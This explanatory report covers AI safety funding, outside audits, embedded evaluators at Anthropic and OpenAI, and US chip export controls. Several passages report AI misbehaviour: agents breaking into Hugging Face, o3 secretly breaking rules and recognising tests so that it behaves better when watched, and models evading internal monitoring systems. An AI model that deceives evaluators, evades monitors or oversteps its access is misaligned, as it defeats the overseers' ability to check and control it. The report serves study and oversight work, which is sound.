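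Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Irving that aims to expand rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Companies also made large promises, but less of that money will go to safety research than the headlines suggested. Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year, for British research on the safety of AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). OpenAI committed $1 billion in September, but for tools, training and technical help to protect essential services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits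 Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Such work may well reduce the harm from misuse, but it is not research into how to control a model.

The main identifiable sums for 2026 total about $2.1 billion: $1,852 million from philanthropy, $36 million from the Alignment Project, $160 million for the AI Security Institute and $50 million from Nvidia. This overstates the year's funding, because the philanthropy figure and the Alignment Project share donors, and the institute may spend its allocation over several years. An Apollo-sized program would be nearly 50 times larger than even this total.

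Money may no longer be the main constraint, at least for the biggest funder. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by a shortage of staff to assess and develop grants, and that the field has more promising projects than people. Money still seems to limit smaller funders. Manifund records that one new program, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026 and could fund 33. Both can be true if many people want to enter the field but few can lead a large research team. Apollo drew on an existing aerospace industry, whereas the safety field has to train many of its own senior people.

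Future funding for safety research may depend on the companies that the researchers study. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their planned stock market listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

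Giving a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion to AI safety would roughly double the 2026 total. But a fall in AI shares would shrink many safety budgets at once, and donors who hold those shares would lose money if researchers persuaded governments to restrain the companies. Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this conflict by donating the shares it buys in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, according to Manifund.

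### The moon and the ghetto

Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any amount of money would be enough. They cite the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in the 1970s why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift people out of poverty. Landing on the moon was very difficult, but everyone agreed on what success would look like. Poverty is what planners call a wicked problem, since people disagree about its causes and no test can show that it has been solved. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety program would be a wicked problem "of the highest order."

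Apollo, like AI safety research, began with uncertainty about methods. When President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, NASA did not know how it would reach the moon, and it took more than a year to decide on sending a small lander down from lunar orbit. The difference is that NASA could check whether it had succeeded, and the moon stayed the same while engineers worked on the problem. AI safety researchers have to protect people from systems that become more capable every few months and may behave differently when tested.

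Still, parts of the problem are much closer to engineering, and funding has produced measurable progress on them. In 2025 researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such material. The models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

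A second result supports both sides. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests, the model secretly broke rules or withheld information in 0.4% of cases, down from 13% before the training. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made it behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

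The objection is stronger against the program as a whole than against its parts. A government cannot promise safe AI by a fixed date, but it can sensibly fund better filters, tests and methods of inspection, just as it funds medical research without expecting to end disease.

The Apollo analogy also has a political weakness, because people who want to build AI faster can use it just as well. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Chessen and Martell answered that the open, civilian Apollo program was a better model than the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Safety and security research was only one of seven parts of their plan, which also included spreading AI through the economy, expanding energy production and building a national store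 of data.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Some critics think that more safety research could make matters worse by helping developers build and sell more powerful systems. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Five years later it helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, and the race that followed sped up AI development.

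The research's funders often present this effect as a benefit. The UK government said at the launch of the Alignment Project that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and DARPA wants AI Forge to support American "AI dominance."

Defenders reply that developers would release powerful models anyway, and that these models would be more dangerous if they ignored instructions. They also point out that methods for detecting deception or shutting down a rogue agent add little to a model's abilities, while methods for making it follow instructions add a lot. This is a reason to give public money first to work that companies have little commercial reason to do. It also strengthens the case for a precise legal definition of safety research, because under a vague one companies would choose the kind that improves their products.

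A different criticism concerns where researchers work. In an interview that Tom Reed summarized for the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective philanthropy, the guest argued that alignment researchers inside AI companies now bring diminishing returns and that safety talent should move to government. The guest wanted AI progress to slow immediately because a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible, and thought that fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders could slow it substantially. The guest also argued that a pause in training would not have to halt economic growth, since society could spend years learning to use existing models.

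## Audits of AI models and developers

The agenda's second step is audits, in which outsiders examine a model or developer against a stated standard. In 2023, audits were rare and there was no agreed standard. By the end of 2026, external evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but there was still no agreed standard.

### What Suleyman wanted to inspect

In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he supported outside scrutiny of AI models through red teaming and audits of their capabilities and scale. He thought it would be fairly easy to document whether a model could coach a non-expert through making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

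A scale audit measures the size of a developer's latest model, usually by its training compute. An auditor can estimate this from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the run. Inflection's planned 22,000 H100 chips could each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform 22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 7 × 10²⁵. Suleyman disclosed his chip numbers so that outsiders could make such estimates, and he thought Google DeepMind should declare the figure for its Gemini model.

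The European Union has since written something similar into law. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. But size is a crude guide to danger. Suleyman pointed out in the same interview that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (weights) in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. Officials can use a scale audit to choose which models to examine, but it doesn't replace the examination itself.

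Suleyman was unsure who should do the audits. He had explored giving academics access, but a doctoral student who learned a company's secrets might well take a job with a competitor two years later. He preferred hiring the consultants who already test companies' computer systems by trying to break in, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. Many of these consultants have security clearances, and their business depends on keeping secrets, yet they can publicly state whether a client meets a standard. DeepMind had also let the philosopher Toby Ord visit almost every week for years. Suleyman valued the visits but did not consider them a practical form of oversight.

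### How an outside evaluation works

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, evaluators first agree with the developer on access. If they can use only the customer version, the model's refusals may hide what it can do. The developer can also give them a version without those refusals, show them the model's written reasoning, or let them study its weights.

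To judge a company's precautions, evaluators also need its documents and access to its staff. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company provided internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, along with a draft of the company's internal review.

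The evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They improve the prompts, connect the model to software tools, retrain it or give it more attempts. A model that gets a difficult laboratory step right in 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An evaluator who allows only one attempt will therefore badly underestimate what a criminal who keeps trying could achieve. A poor result also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a more skillful tester might have found it.

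Next they compare the results with a threshold. In the weapons case, they might ask whether novices using the model do much better than novices with only a search engine. For autonomous work, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Developers usually set the thresholds for action in their own safety policies, so two companies can draw different conclusions from the same result.

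Finally, the evaluators write a report, and the developer may ask them to remove confidential information. The contract determines whether they can publish without the developer's permission and whether they can tell readers what was removed. If they can't disclose what was removed, readers can't tell whether a report without bad news had any to begin with.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

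Until recently, outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind that attack, because the behavior arose much earlier in development.

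Rare failures are another reason to look beyond tests. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The evaluator would need to run about 3,000 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%. A developer whose staff give a model millions of tasks can collect far more evidence than any outsider could produce. An outsider can use that evidence only if the developer keeps records and shares them.

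Auditors of a company, unlike testers of a model, check whether the developer did what its safety policy promised, whether its monitoring works, and who can overrule an engineer with safety concerns. METR tried a limited audit of this kind in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start operating outside their developers' control.

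### From voluntary tests to legal duties

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, most of them in partnership with the developer. METR evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, since anyone can download their weights. Releasing weights allows this kind of independent testing, but it also removes some protections against misuse.

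Apollo Research started in 2023. For the AI safety summit that Britain held that November, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users, according to the group's review of its first year (Apollo Research, 2024). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before release, according to Feiner, in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*.

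The EU has gone furthest in making such practices mandatory. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and lets the Commission demand access to the models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic supported both state laws but argues that transparency alone is not enough, and wants governments to require developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators.

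Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the auditing profession needs its own rules. Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI intends to develop standards for audits. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage argues that auditors should examine whole organizations instead of single models. Kahn also reports that the institute had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough to pay 14 staff for two years. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* notes that insurers and business customers might require audits if governments don't.

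### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, much more than any law required (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

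Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) read this as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete.

Suleyman responded two days later in an interview with Fortune. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that he wanted companies to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties," much as he had in 2023. He said AI companies had discussed embedded evaluators for years but that four obstacles remained: finding a neutral third party, defining the evaluators' role, setting a start date, and settling the details with regulators.

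Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

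METR published its first findings three weeks later. It had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but the company did not stop METR from publishing it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) had reported that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's conclusions.

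Anthropic could still redact the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a report meant to warn about acceleration could add to it. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence removed, but readers have to trust its judgment of what the evidence meant.

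In an earlier, shorter exercise from July 21 to August 11, OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this claim.

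In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.)
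- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analyzing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own access as "scoped," meaning that it covers agreed subjects. An employee who hears about a problem in casual conversation might look into it, but a visitor with scoped access may have no right to do so.

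Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. He also noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

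The companies therefore have not settled what an embedded evaluator does, and neither have regulators. On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation require both audits and embedded evaluators.

### Auditors who depend on the companies

Suleyman's remaining obstacle, finding a neutral third party, is harder. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

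The most persuasive argument is that evaluators have no authority to make a company act. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR also knows that other companies are watching how it behaves. The charge of bias is weaker, at least on the record so far, because METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

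Auditors also depend on AI companies in subtler, financial ways. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Its income comes from donors, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. AVERI also accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It accepts donations from people who work at AI companies. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

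Commercial evaluators are more exposed to conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture comes closest to the commercial testers Suleyman preferred in 2023, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt that business. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks much like contract work.

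Suleyman's worry about leaks has led to stricter rules. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). OpenAI's protocol includes cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which could address his fear that evaluators would go straight to a competitor. Outside evaluators are still a target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

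### Models that recognize tests

Better access doesn't help much if a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo found signs of this in 2025, when training a model against deception also made it more likely to recognize tests.

The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators will see misbehavior in only 1% of their tests, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong figure.

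Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may also be better at recognizing them. They can also use interpretability research to look inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test, or rely less on tests and study what the model did when it was working normally. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the controls on them during internal use, and METR will study records from training. This evidence is harder for a model to fake, but only the company can supply it, so evaluators depend more on the company for access when models can recognize tests.

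### No agreed standard for passing

Financial auditors check accounts against published rules, and other auditors can check the same accounts, but AI evaluators have no equivalent. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that there are no standards for auditing the safety and security of AI, and Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Suleyman's plan for commercial testers assumed such standards would exist, since the testers were supposed to state publicly whether a company complied with them.

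AVERI has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, from limited to very high, which rise as auditors get more access and examine more. The levels should help readers tell a quick test from a thorough investigation, but they grade the audit rather than the model, so a thoroughly audited model could still be dangerous. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other evaluators will struggle to repeat an assessment if most of the evidence is confidential.

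A real standard would have to specify a limit and a consequence. For example, it might forbid a developer to use a model internally until auditors are 95% confident that the model tries to evade monitoring in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Even if auditors found no attempts, they would need about 300,000 representative tasks to reach that confidence. Somebody would also have to choose the limit and have the power to enforce it. When METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, it had no standard for judging whether that was too fast, and no rule required Anthropic to slow down.

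## Chips, cloud and talent as choke points

The agenda's third step would let governments slow AI development without judging particular models. A choke point is a stage in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or people that a government can slow everyone downstream by acting there. Suleyman and Bhaskar wanted to use choke points for "buying time" (a phrase 80,000 Hours quoted back to Suleyman) so that people could do more safety work. They expected this leverage to last about five years, according to *Ten Steps Towards Containment (Ch14)* (2026), survival8's summary of their chapter. The United States has since used its hold on chips repeatedly, but its aim has been to stay ahead of China.

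### Why the supply chain is narrow

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a handful of companies dominate each stage of making and running them:

- Lithography: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.
- Manufacturing: TSMC in Taiwan makes 80% to 90% of the most advanced chips, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a ban on advanced sales to China.
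- Design: the same work credits three American companies with more than 75% of advanced chip design. Nvidia leads in AI chips.
- Memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.
- Cloud: Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 60% of the world's cloud computing, so many developers rent their chips from one of them.

These stages are hard to enter. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV into a commercial product, and each machine costs well over $100 million. A chipmaker without one has to expose the same layer several times with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

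No single country controls the whole chip supply chain. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and advised European leaders to use ASML to bargain for access to AI models. Washington has mostly persuaded its allies to use this choke point to restrict access instead. ASML has not been able to sell EUV machines to China since 2019. From 2022 to 2024, American officials pressed the Dutch government to restrict an older type as well, and in 2023 the Dutch began requiring licenses for some of those machines. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* treats the talks as a test of how much bargaining power a smaller country gets from such a company.

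### Suleyman's condition for every buyer

In an interview published on September 1, 2023, Suleyman told the Financial Times that the United States should make every buyer of Nvidia chips accept at least the White House commitments of that July, and probably more. He called the chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*).

Suleyman's idea was very different from the controls already in force. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that same weekend that the government was trying to choke China's military capacity, and that American companies could still sell China billions of dollars' worth of less advanced chips. Suleyman's condition would have applied equally to a start-up in California and a company in Beijing, and either could have bought chips by accepting it. A control aimed only at China doesn't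 affect the American companies that train the most capable models.

The proposal had practical problems. Export law covers goods that leave the country, so Congress would probably have had to pass a new law for domestic buyers, and Suleyman put the odds of AI legislation at "very low." Chips also work for years after they are sold. The government could threaten to withhold the next shipment, but it would have to make sure that buyers who rented out their chips held their customers to the same condition. The July commitments were also so general that officials would have struggled to prove a breach.

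Suleyman also stood to gain. Inflection had already signed the commitments, so the condition would have changed little for it while binding its competitors. Nvidia was also an investor in Inflection.

None of the US export rules issued between then and December 2026 made chip sales depend on the buyer's AI safety practices.

### US controls, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

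| Nvidia chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | License required since April 2025; sales reopened that July |
| H800 | 15,800, with slower links | No sales after the October 2023 rules |
| H100 | 15,800 | No sales from October 2022; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H200 | 15,800, with more memory | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | No sales |

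The rules of October 7, 2022 covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing performance, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and one on the speed of links to other chips. Wilse-Samson explains in *Chapter 4* that the rules also stopped sales of advanced chipmaking equipment and applied to foreign products made with American technology. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

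BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, so the H800 exceeded the limit. It also added a measure of performance density to stop companies from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS extended the equipment controls from China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models than training them.

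On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a far broader set of controls, the AI diffusion rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists its main parts as licensing of advanced chips worldwide, new controls on the weights of closed models, and security standards for approved data centers. Close allies were largely exempt, while most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for approved operators.

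The diffusion rule came closest to Suleyman's condition. It was meant to give chips and models to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations," in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But these measures mainly protected chips and weights from theft and diversion. A company could have met the data center standards and still trained a dangerous model.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

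The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gains if China depends on American-designed chips.

### H200 sales and remote access

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but would now consider each application for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within these limits, but the B200 does not.

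Exporters must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. So a government can attach detailed conditions to a chip sale, as Suleyman wanted. But the laboratory checks the chips' performance, and nobody has to check the models the buyer trains on them.

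Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad or buy them through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have obtained Blackwell chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) said that exporters still needed licenses to supply Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

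An export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers rented computing power. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export rule. Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centers count as one, and that the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after buying the chips.

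Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40% of full speed, they would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's notification threshold. A Chinese company that stayed within the limit therefore could not rent enough chips from one data center to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

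The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and US-headquartered companies that report monthly. The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

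### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

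- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

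A law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which matters after the 2025 changes, but the bills could still fail. Nvidia lobbied against a related measure in 2025, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defense bill.

Days before Scott's committee questioned Huang at a hearing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Like Suleyman's proposal, Nvidia's plan has a seller impose a condition on its customers, but the condition concerns where the chips are, not how customers use them.

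### Effects on Chinese AI

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the H800 probably slowed Chinese companies by 30% to 50%. They could make up for that by buying up to 50% more chips, so he did not think the controls held them back much. A rough calculation supports this. If the computing power used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, a company that needs 1.5 times as many chips for the same result falls behind by about three and a half months (log 1.5 ÷ log 4 = 0.29 years). If it needs 1.3 times as many, it falls behind by a little over two months.

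The estimate was out of date within weeks, because the October 2023 rules ended H800 sales. Suleyman expected losing access to the next generation of chips, now called Blackwell, to slow China much more.

Chinese engineers also found ways to get more from the chips they had. The International Center for Law & Economics describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, to managing communication between chips so that it could make better use of the rest. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* calls it reasonable to attribute such gains to the chip ban, since companies that can buy the best chips have less reason to use them efficiently. But American developers can use the same methods on far more chips.

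China's chip industry has grown quickly. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, almost 11 times as much. Futurum also notes that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is limited to older production methods without EUV machines, and that Huawei has relied partly on TSMC for its Ascend 910C chip. A country can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, because total computing power is quality times quantity, a guest explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. But Chinese factories would then have to make many more chips than their rivals, with worse equipment.

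Smuggling fills part of the shortage. Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

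Even so, the shortage seems to be real. Introl, a company that installs data centers, concludes in *BIS Export Policy Shift* that the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how regulators see the rule. If the report is accurate, renting chips overseas had been a large loophole in the controls, and closing it could slow China more than Suleyman estimated in 2023.

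The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

### Distillation

Distillation may explain part of the difference. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model can then pick up abilities that the stronger model's developer used far more computing power to create. Distillation still requires chips, and it works better for catching up than for overtaking, since the weaker model learns mainly what the stronger one can already do.

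On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

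If the US official is right, the seven-month gap is a poor measure of how well the chip controls work. The controls may have left Chinese companies much less able to make discoveries of their own, while copying kept their models close behind. Faster American progress would also give Chinese developers better models to copy. Export officials can do little about the copying, but the American companies can refuse service to customers they suspect of distillation.

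### Talent

Skilled people are scarce too, and only a small share of AI researchers have worked on a frontier training run. But governments find people harder to control than chips, since an engineer can change jobs, emigrate or publish.

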